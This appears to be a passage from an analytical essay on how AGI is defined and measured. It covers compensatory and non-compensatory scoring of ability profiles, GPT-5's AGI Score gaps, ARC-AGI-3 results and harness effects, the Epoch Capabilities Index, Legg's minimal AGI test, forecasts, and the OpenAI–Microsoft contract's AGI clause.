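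The non-compensatory version predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for the compensatory one, and did better on the standard measures that penalise extra complexity. Larger models and longer written reasoning improved one of the two abilities, working out which actions are possible and what they would change, but barely helped with the other, working out which situations a plan could ever reach.

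However, the test put the compensatory version at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues add the two abilities in the same way for every question, so the sum is one number per model and the two-ability version is equivalent to a one-ability version. The usual compensatory formula, which *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) sets out, lets questions differ in how much they draw on each ability. Huang and colleagues make a good case that planning involves more than one ability, but a weaker case that the abilities can't make up for each other.

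Some evidence points the other way. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) compares models' ability profiles with how they carry out tasks. Models with strong knowledge or reasoning could still choose the wrong action or fail to recover from a mistake, while consistent execution could make up for a weaker profile. Strength in one ability probably makes up for weakness in another on some tasks but not others. For example, a translator with a poor memory can use a dictionary, but a good memory won't help someone translate a letter if they can't read.

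Fourati's penalty therefore rests mainly on a definition. Fourati writes that an AI that fails completely at long-term memory or perception can't count as general, whatever its average. This is a reasonable way to use the word "general", but no experiment could prove it correct. The exponents and the floor determine the exact size of the penalty.

### Would people pass?

A completely blind person would presumably score 0 for visual processing. Their geometric mean would then be 0, and they would score at most 38% on Fourati's measure, even with full marks for everything else. Few people would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues avoid this result by noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A defender of the strict rules could also apply them only to abilities such as reasoning and memory, but would then have to explain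 which abilities are essential.

Sighted people with no impairment would often fail too. Suppose that ten abilities follow a normal distribution and that every pair correlates at 0.5, which is roughly the average for human tests. A random person then has a 1 in 11 chance of being above the median on all ten, so about 91% of people would fail a rule that requires this.

Fourati doesn't report human scores either, so nobody knows how far below 100% most people would fall on the stricter measure.

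A lower pass mark would be easier to defend. Requiring every ability to reach, say, the 10th percentile would rule out a system with no lasting memory but would not require systems to be good at everything. This would still exclude some people, but it would fit Fourati's concern about catastrophic gaps better than a formula that penalises unevenness at every level of ability.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

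Designers of computer benchmarks face the same choice. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) argues that the choice of mean should depend on what someone wants to know. Suppose one computer takes 1 minute on one job and 9 on another, while a second computer takes 4 minutes on each. The first looks faster by geometric mean (3 minutes against 4), but someone who needs both jobs done should buy the second, which finishes them in 8 minutes instead of 10.

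A plain average with published weights is good enough for a rough summary of how much a system can do. It responds to every improvement, and anyone can check it. The Token Efficiency Index usefully suggests also treating a large gap between the plain and geometric means as a warning that a high total depends on strong abilities making up for weak ones. An evaluator should then look for the weak ability rather than report the geometric mean as a second grade.

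The lowest score shows more directly than any mean whether a system lacks an essential ability. Requiring every ability to reach a pass mark is the same rule with a yes-or-no answer. The lowest score is useless for tracking progress, since it is 0 for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. It is also sensitive to noise. A system that should pass all ten tests, but has a 5% chance of failing each one by bad luck, will fail at least one about 40% of the time. An evaluator who uses this rule should repeat the failed tests before announcing a result.

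Item-response models suit prediction because researchers can test them on answers that weren't used to fit them. The models estimate how informative each question is, so nobody has to set the weights by hand, but a battery with more mathematics questions will still produce a score that leans towards mathematics. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a model of this kind to place many AI systems on one scale. Researchers choose whether such a model lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, but they can use the data to check which version predicts better.

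Publishing only the profile, as Burnell and colleagues propose, discards the least information. But profiles seldom show one system as clearly ahead as GPT-5 was of GPT-4. If two systems are equally good overall and a separate coin toss decides which one leads on each ability, the chance that one of them leads on all ten is 2 in 1,024. Readers who want a ranking will calculate their own totals.

A profile is still the best starting point for choosing a system for a particular job, because the abilities can be weighted by their importance to that job. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems on 18 abilities and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much each ability mattered for their work. The systems' scores varied more across abilities than between model families, so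 a single ranking of the models would have left out most of the variation.

Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their weights show how important an ability is, but not how much of it a job requires. For a hypothetical assistant that looks after a client for months, the weights might be 40% for memory storage and 20% each for memory retrieval, reading and reasoning. GPT-5's 2025 profile gives it a mediocre 42% for that job, even though it would forget the client after every session. An employer should first rule out systems that lack an essential ability, then average the scores of only those that remain.

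## Reading progress from repeated scores

GPT-5's profile is more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for a newer model. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Hendrycks's organisation launched a dashboard in late 2025 that tracks the industry's progress towards AGI by the same definition. But the dashboard ranks models by their average on a few benchmarks, and that average doesn't convert into points for the ten abilities.

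To see how far models have come since GPT-5, readers therefore have to check its gaps one at a time. GPT-5 missed 43 points, and a later model can score higher only by earning some of them. GPT-5 lost 10 points for memory storage, 7 for speed, 6 each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, 4 for hearing, 3 for reasoning and 1 for knowledge.

### The gaps that GPT-5 left

GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points for induction. AI Frontiers reports that models did worse than most people on Raven's puzzles shown as pictures, but the top models scored 15 to 40 points better when the same puzzles came as text, which put them ahead of most people. The points GPT-5 missed were probably for the picture format. The best later evidence comes from the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which also require finding a rule. Two versions of GPT-5 had solved about 10% and 18% of them, while ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2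 at 95.8% in November 2026. GPT-6.2 would probably do well on Raven's puzzles too, at least as text, but its percentile on the private sets is unknown.

The single point for adaptation depends on a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning. ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability with small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says the games test novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, so it could probably pass the card-sorting test too.

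Working out the rules of one game is easier than getting better over many games. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, Epoch AI saw little evidence that the models learned from experience. Astra came out two months later, so the result may not hold for it.

EBR-bench matters more for memory storage, the largest gap. Developers have worked on this problem in two ways, one of which is better note-taking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that models in Codex, the company's coding tool, previously compressed their history into a summary whenever the context window filled up, and could lose details such as why a fix had failed. Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. This should help with long projects, but the AGI Score's rules give no credit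 for notes or search.

The other approach is to keep changing the model's weights. AI consultant Alan Thompson's running list of milestones, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (2026), includes an example from Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. Cursor turns users' responses into training rewards and releases an improved model as often as every five hours. This is a kind of learning from experience, but because Cursor pools the responses, the model might become better at editing code without remembering what a particular user told it last week. Thompson also lists a method from ByteDance and Peking University that lets a model adjust some of its weights while in use, and calls it a stepping stone. No leading model appears to have passed the AGI Score's memory tests.

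There is little evidence on false recall. A model needs a hallucination rate below 5% on the SimpleQA questions to earn the 4 points. According to AI Frontiers, GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of them, while Anthropic's Claude models did this much less often and came close to human rates. Progress since then has been uneven. GPT-5.5 led several general rankings after its release in April 2026, but it was more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers confidently.

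GPT-5 scored 0 out of 2 on visual reasoning, but AI Frontiers reports that models had been improving rapidly at it before that score came out. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with 88.9% for people. On another test, which asks whether a video is physically plausible, the best models barely beat chance.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. In an experiment on Thompson's list, AI models flew a small drone around an office to find and follow a person. Claude Fable 5 beat the baseline set by people working with AI on four of the experiment's five parts. Both tasks probably require good vision, but neither involves mentally rotating or folding shapes, which the AGI Score tests.

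Speed has a similar problem. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes for each OSWorld task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. The AGI Score's speed tests use much simpler tasks, such as drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, and compare a model with an average adult rather than with an older model.

These six gaps account for 26 of the 43 missing points. The evidence of progress is good for induction and adaptation, which make up 3 of the 26 points, and weak or indirect for the other 23.

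### Forecasts of the score

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that an AGI Score of 100% was unlikely within the next year. They were almost certainly right, because a perfect score requires all 10 points for memory storage, and models still showed little sign of lasting learning in July 2026. The prediction was also fairly safe, since missing a single point anywhere keeps a model below 100%.

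Adam Khoja, a co-author, made a bolder forecast in AI Frontiers. He gave a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

A model with no memory storage can't score more than 90%, so a score above 95% requires at least 6 of the 10 memory points. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, give an 80% chance that a system will earn at least 8 of them by the end of 2028. A model with only 6 or 7 would have to be almost perfect at everything else, so nearly all the ways to pass 95% also involve earning at least 8. Khoja's two forecasts, 80% for memory and 50% for a score above 95%, then imply that if someone solves the memory problem by the end of 2028, the chance of a score above 95% by that date is about 0.5/0.8,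 or 63%. The remaining 37% covers the other gaps and the possibility that a company has such a model but doesn't release it.

Traders on a small prediction market, *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, were less optimistic. In December 2025 they gave a 44% chance by 2030 and 70% by 2035. None of these forecasts can be checked until somebody grades the model by hand.

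### Ceilings and coarse steps

GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so the proofs of major conjectures that OpenAI's models have produced since then can't raise that part of the AGI Score. Someone who followed only the total would miss some of the most impressive progress of 2026.

Ordinary benchmarks have ceilings too. In ARC Prize's results from June to November 2026, ten entries have identical scores on the oldest ARC puzzles. Three of them show how much entries with the same score can differ.

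| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |

A score can also miss progress that falls between two steps of its scale. Suppose a model's hallucination rate falls from 30% to 6%. Users would notice that it invents a fifth as many answers, but its AGI Score would stay the same. If the rate then fell to 4%, the score would rise by 4 points.

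The steps on Google DeepMind's grid are much larger. Its developers place both the first version of ChatGPT and a model that can prove a famous conjecture at the Emerging level. The rating may be correct, because the newer model still has serious gaps, but it doesn't show how much has changed. Publishing the raw test results next to the level or the points would solve most of this problem.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

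ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite problem, because progress on it looks extremely sudden. A player has to complete each level of a game in as few actions as possible. The launch scores below come from *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026), and the later scores come from ARC Prize.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
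| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Google and Anthropic also had models above 97% by 9 November.

The scoring rule explains part of this pattern. Harvey describes a penalty that squares the model's efficiency. If a person needs *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model's score is

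(*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 100%.

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. Suppose a model could complete every level and kept halving the number of actions it needed.

| Actions compared with a person | Score |
|---|---|
| 16 times as many | 0.4% |
| 8 times as many | 1.6% |
| 4 times as many | 6.3% |
| twice as many | 25% |
| the same number | 100% |

Steady improvement would thus appear as almost no change in scores for a long time, followed by a large jump. One critic quoted by Harvey argued that the method was meant to produce low scores.

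However, the models don't seem to have improved in this way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people. The scores therefore probably rose mainly because models understood more of the games, and the squared penalty was less important.

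ARC Prize set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Leaving out the players who gave up probably makes the baseline harder to beat than a typical person's performance. ARC Prize claims only that humans can solve every environment. Harvey writes that all the human testers solved every environment on their first try, but if they had, ARC Prize would have had no need to exclude anyone from the baseline.

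Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The score can't reflect this because it is capped at 100%, which a model reaches by matching the baseline. A future model that needed only a tenth of the actions would get the same score.

### How much the harness changed

Those efficiency figures, like Astra's near-perfect score, come from only one of the two main harnesses that ARC Prize used. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six settings for how much it reasons.

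| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's reasoning setting barely affects its score with the provider's harness, but with the standard harness the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting. Oddly, Astra does better there with no reasoning than with a little. Its main difficulty in the standard harness therefore seems to be keeping track of what it has already worked out.

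Which result is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same simple interface, and believes that a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. There is a good case for using the provider's harness to compare Astra with people. A person doesn't forget their train of thought after every move, so a harness that erases it gives the model a handicap that no human player had. But the human players had no scratch pad, so even the standard harness gives the model some help they lacked.

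According to Harvey, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objected at the launch to elaborate harnesses on much the same grounds as to hand-built puzzle solvers, that the intelligence belongs to the people who build them. This would be a strong objection to a harness with hints about particular games, but it is weaker against one that only preserves the model's own reasoning.

The choice of harness also affects the size of the jump. ARC Prize announced in September that it would report scores from both harnesses from then on, so the earlier scores probably came from the standard one. If so, the like-for-like change is from 0.37% in March to 62.7% in September, rather than to 99.95%. That is still a very large improvement in six months, but ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

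### An index without a human standard

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a much smoother picture. It combines results from many benchmarks, so a model can keep rising after the easier ones reach their ceilings. Epoch AI treats each benchmark much as an item-response model treats a single question. In a simple form, a model's expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *k* is how steeply scores rise with capability.

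An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose *k* is 0.2 and a model's capability rises from 150 to 162.5. Its score rises from 27% to 82% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 155, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% on one with a difficulty of 130. Someone who saw only the easier benchmark would think the model had barely improved.

The scale has no natural zero and no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience. In its data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5, released in June, has the highest score, about 162.5 (90% interval 159 to 166). That is about 12.5 points above GPT-5, which came out ten months earlier. This rate of improvement is close to the trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. The trend for earlier models, which didn't reason before answering, was 6 points a year.

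When the index began, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a gain of 12.5 points would mean that models could handle tasks nearly six times as long. The data end a day before Astra's release. If the trend continued, the leading model in early December 2026 would score about 169 (90% interval: 165 to 175).

The index can hide large differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6, a difference within the uncertainty, but Opus 5 scored about four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. A single test is better than an average over many benchmarks for noticing when models gain a particular ability, though the average is a better measure of the general pace of progress.

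Without a human standard, the ECI also can't show whether a model is above or below the median person. It could keep rising for years while models still scored zero for memory storage, as long as the benchmarks didn't require it. Its advantage is that people can use it without agreeing on what AGI means. Epoch AI could add a human reference point by giving people the same benchmarks, although many of the hardest ones would be far too difficult for most people.

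Repeated scores are comparable only if the scale stays the same. Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift when new results come in, even if nobody has tested that model again. On 3 September, Willison (2026) quoted the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis as placing Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index, and 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Astra level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points ahead of Sol. Such a quick change probably came from the index or the testing conditions rather than the model.

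### A countdown at 98%

Thompson's countdown shows that a percentage means little without a procedure for calculating it. The countdown stood at 95% in October 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57%, and it reached 98% in July 2026.

Part of the difference comes from the definition. Thompson starts from the performance of a median human but also requires a body that can act in the physical world, which the AGI Score does not. The countdown therefore depends heavily on robots. Its latest step was for a Google DeepMind model that can control a whole humanoid robot. Thompson notes that the robot screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts, and that assembling IKEA furniture, one of the remaining milestones, is not yet possible.

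The rest of the difference arises because Thompson awards points by personal judgement of each piece of news, without a fixed set of tests or a formula. The countdown moved from 95% to 96% in November 2025 because of a Google DeepMind paper about models that keep learning after training. That paper would add nothing to the AGI Score until a model passed the memory tests. The countdown moved to 97% in January 2026, when Google and Boston Dynamics announced a robotics partnership that had not yet produced any results.

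## Deciding where on the scale AGI begins

A scale lets people describe a system without calling it AGI. Anyone who still wants a yes or no on whether it is AGI has to choose a cut-off, and the cut-offs differ widely between scales.

Morris and colleagues say that Competent AGI, the level above Emerging on their grid, best matches many older definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues put AGI at 100% of their score. Burnell and colleagues describe systems that score above the median on all ten faculties and systems that score at the 99th percentile on all ten, but don't say which would be AGI. OpenAI's scale doesn't identify any level as AGI, as The Enlightened Spectator's *Artificial General Intelligence* points out. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the Levels of AGI paper with Morris, has his own cut-off, "minimal AGI".

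| Possible cut-off | People in the comparison | What the system must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI | adults with the relevant skill | reach the median on most tasks | not reached, according to Google DeepMind researchers |
| Minimal AGI | typical people | match them on every task in a large battery, then survive a search for failures | not reached, according to Legg |
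| AGI Score of 100% | a well-educated adult | get full marks for all ten abilities | 57% for GPT-5, with no newer score |
| Median on all ten faculties | a broad sample of adults | beat half of the sample on each faculty | no published profile |
| 99th percentile on all ten faculties | a broad sample of adults | beat 99% of the sample on each faculty | no published profile |
| OpenAI's five levels | different or unspecified at each level | no level marked as AGI | depends on the level chosen |

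Someone could call either of the two faculty-based cut-offs "human-level", but one is far harder to reach, even though both use the same tests and the same people. Suppose again that ten abilities are normally distributed and every pair correlates at 0.5. About 1 person in 11 is above the median on all ten, but only about 1 in 100,000 is at or above the 99th percentile on all ten.

Competent AGI and minimal AGI cover different tasks. Most people can't draft a legal contract, so an AI that drafts contracts badly could still be a minimal AGI. On Google DeepMind's grid, the same AI would count as weak at drafting contracts because it is compared with people who have that skill.

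The averaging rule makes no difference if the cut-off is an AGI Score of 100%, since every kind of mean gives 100% when all ten abilities are perfect. It does matter at lower cut-offs. At 95%, a system could lack half the points for memory storage and still pass.

### Legg's minimal AGI

Legg proposed a two-stage test in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* in December 2025. First, the AI attempts perhaps thousands of cognitive tasks for which the testers know how people typically perform. If it falls short on any, it isn't AGI. If it passes, a team spends a month or two looking for another cognitive task that people can typically do but the AI can't. The team may examine the system's inner workings. If the team finds no such task, Legg would accept that, for most practical purposes, the AI is a minimal AGI.

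Levels of AGI lacks a complete task list, and the search makes up for this weakness. A company also can't train its model on questions the team hasn't thought of yet.

However, the result depends on how hard the team looks. Suppose an AI has one remaining weakness, and each tester has a 1% chance of finding it in any week. Over eight weeks, ten testers would miss it 45% of the time, while 50 testers would miss it only 2% of the time. Legg's test would need to specify the number of testers and the length of the search so that two companies could compare their results.

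Legg keeps the bar low because a much higher one would exclude many people. But allowing no failures raises it again. If 99% of people can do each of 1,000 tasks, and success on one task is independent of success on the others, only about 1 person in 23,000 can do them all. The real share would be larger because people who do well on one task tend to do well on others. Still, testers should also give people the whole battery to find out how many surprising failures a typical person has.

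Gary Marcus has objected to using typical people as the standard. In 2024 Legg defined AGI as an AI that beats the typical person at "virtually all" of the mental tasks that people can normally do. In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, Marcus called this a subtle redefinition that dramatically moved the goalposts from the version he and Legg had discussed in public a year earlier. Legg's later test still uses typical people as the standard, but it is stricter in another way, because it doesn't allow the few failures that "virtually all" would.

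Legg places full AGI above minimal AGI. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thinking, including rare feats such as inventing a new theory in physics. AI can achieve some feats near the top of the human range before it reaches minimal AGI. OpenAI's models, for example, have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but Legg still considers minimal AGI to be in the future.

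To reach what Shane Legg calls "minimal AGI", AI must stop failing at things that ordinary people can do. In 2025 he gave even odds of this happening by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. On 25 November 2026, about 13 months before the start of 2028, he put the chance of minimal AGI before that year at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

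Forecasts with other cut-offs can differ by decades. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether the forecast "AGI 2027" can be graded, compares several of them. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In a survey in April and May 2026, before the mathematical proofs of October, the panel's median date was 2050. Its forecasts probably differ from Legg's partly because the panel was more pessimistic about progress, but it was also predicting a much harder achievement.

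"AGI 2027" comes from the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which gives no definition. The report grades its own forecasts every year, and it judged two of the previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Its rule is to check every condition in a forecast, not just the easiest, but Lee points out that the AGI forecast has no conditions to check.

### People who say AGI is here and people who deny it

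In an interview published in January 2025, Altman said of OpenAI's five levels that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". He was probably right, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already called chatbots AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which seems close to level 5. Two people could agree that a model is on level 2 and disagree about whether it is AGI only because they use different cut-offs.

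Altman later proposed, on a podcast quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, that people agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and had not yet changed the world much. This view depends on a low cut-off for AGI, which he didn't tie to a level, a test or a group of people.

He suggested turning to superintelligence instead. His candidate definition is a system that does a better job as US president, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could, even with AI's help. This is again a short list of pass-fail tests. It also uses an unusual reference group, people assisted by AI. A person with a good AI adviser could do whatever it recommends, so the system beats such a person only once human judgement makes the results worse.

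Greg Brockman was more cautious than his phrase "the AGI era" suggests. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler quotes a news report in which Brockman, asked by a reporter if this was a formal declaration, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", a description that no test result could contradict.

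OpenAI's charter offers a more definite standard, but the company didn't use it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. The omission doesn't show that Astra would have done badly. In outside tests, Artificial Analysis found that Astra did better than its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks but worse on a benchmark weighted by economic value.

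The launch also drew attention to Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which depends on the choice of tools, or harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people widely compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's defence, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, is that commercial developers normally fit a harness to each model.

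That is a good reason to report both scores, but it doesn't support the claim that Astra in particular is AGI. The Next Web also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to completing every level when it used a harness from Nvidia. If success with a suitable harness were enough, Opus 5 would have about as strong a claim to being AGI as Astra.

ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't yet the evidence to call Astra AGI. The organisation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, strength in some skills can't make up for the inability to acquire others, so no score on a set of games could settle whether a system is AGI. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, so it hasn't raised its standard in response to Astra.

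Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued the opposing view in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". They maintain that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual person has either. They therefore let great breadth outweigh particular failures, and their conclusion that AI already has human-level intelligence depends on doing so.

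Their argument works well against the strictest cut-offs, which nearly everyone would fail. It is less convincing against a rule that sets only a low minimum for each ability. For memory, such a minimum might be remembering tomorrow what a colleague says today, which almost anyone can do but a model without notes can't.

The writer Benjamin Todd reached the opposite verdict a few months before Astra came out. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, accepts that AI is superhuman at some tasks but denies that it is AGI, because it is worse than almost all humans at others. He also rejects comparisons with randomly chosen people, since employers hire specialists. His answer therefore depends on a skilled reference group and on limiting compensation. Some of his examples are already out of date:

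- Todd wrote that AI couldn't pilot a drone. Models have since flown one around an office to find and follow a person.
- He wrote that the best models couldn't beat the children's game Pokémon. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed using only what it sees on the screen.
- He wrote that models couldn't learn from experience for longer than about a week. Notes help with this, but no leading model appears to have solved it.

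In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that his 2025 forecasts had been too slow. His argument about AGI still stands if one serious gap is enough to rule AGI out, but fewer gaps remain.

Todd also considers the reply that models already have the raw intelligence and only need the right software around them. He thinks some gaps are in the models themselves, and argues that even if they weren't, software that nobody has built doesn't count. One reader objected that tools change people's results just as much, since a mathematician can do far more with a pencil than without one, and more still with a computer algebra program. This objection applies to any human-level cut-off that doesn't specify which tools the humans may use.

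Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and Suleyman, also says AGI isn't here. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects it in two to three years, and that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has suggested an "Einstein Test", which would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity. This guards against memorised answers, because the theory didn't exist in 1911. But the test's reference group is nearly Einstein alone, whereas Legg's is the typical person.

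### The contract that needed an answer

For most of this period, disagreements about AGI had no practical consequences, except for OpenAI and Microsoft, whose contract gave the word legal force. Willison traced the contract's terms through the companies' public statements and press reports.

| Date | What the terms said about AGI | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft | OpenAI's board |
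| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | not made public |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI | OpenAI would declare it, and an independent expert panel would verify the declaration |
| April 2026 | payments no longer depended on technical progress | nobody |

In 2019 OpenAI had only the charter's definition, which doesn't specify how much work counts as "most". The board that would interpret it was also a party to the dispute, since declaring AGI would cut off Microsoft's commercial access to the new technology. The Enlightened Spectator's report points out that when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, whoever controlled the board also controlled the power to declare AGI. By then, Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion.

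The profit definition's $100 billion threshold, though it looks much more precise, measured what investors were owed rather than what an AI could do. The Information, which reported the definition, explained that the figure was roughly the maximum profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The threshold makes sense as a business term because it would have protected Microsoft from losing access before OpenAI could pay it.

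A profit test could misjudge intelligence, because a company could build a very general AI and make little money if competitors offered the same thing for less, while a narrow system could earn a fortune. Legg makes the second objection to Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million, which he thinks a trading algorithm might pass without being able to do anything else. The reported wording required the ability to generate the profits, so someone would have had to judge that ability in advance, and the parties couldn't have settled the question by checking the accounts.

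The expert panel of October 2025 dealt with the conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 even if the panel never verified AGI. But the companies didn't publish the definition the panel would apply. In February 2026 they said only that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

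A panel deciding in September 2026 whether Astra was AGI could have said yes by Brockman's standard but would have said no by Hassabis's, even though both men knew what Astra could do. Independent judges can prevent a party from choosing the answer that suits it, but they need an agreed standard to apply.

In April 2026 the companies replaced most of this with dates and amounts. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Brockman confirmed in September that the term "AGI" no longer had a contractual trigger.

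The companies may have had other commercial reasons for the change. Still, they had seven years and ample legal help to find a workable definition of AGI, and they ended up with a contract that doesn't need one. The change also made it less risky to talk about AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have called in the panel and put Microsoft's exclusive rights at risk. Brockman's announcement, four months after the change, had no such effect.

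### The case for dropping the threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want everyone to do what the two companies did. In their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone", they argue that no level of capability will bring sudden economic or safety effects, because AI affects the world through products, and firms take years or decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. They contrast this with the first nuclear test, which was unmistakable and had immediate strategic consequences. Businesses and governments wouldn't learn what to do next from an announcement of AGI.

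Altman's remark that AGI went by without changing the world much seems to support them. But Todd thinks AGI could cause explosive economic growth or leave humans without control, so the lack of upheaval suggests to him that it hasn't arrived. He worries that people who hear that it has will ask why things aren't crazier, and stop preparing.

They disagree about whether AI can speed up its own development. If AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply, there will be a threshold with sudden effects after all. But that threshold would be for research ability, and a system could cross it while still being poor at other things. Todd himself says AI might automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. That possibility weakens the case for watching a general threshold, even if he is right about the danger.

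Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors object to AGI as a goal, not just as a milestone. Their 2025 paper "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" argues that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things and makes choices about values look technical. They recommend that the field pursue more specific and more varied goals, and that people outside it have a larger role in choosing them.

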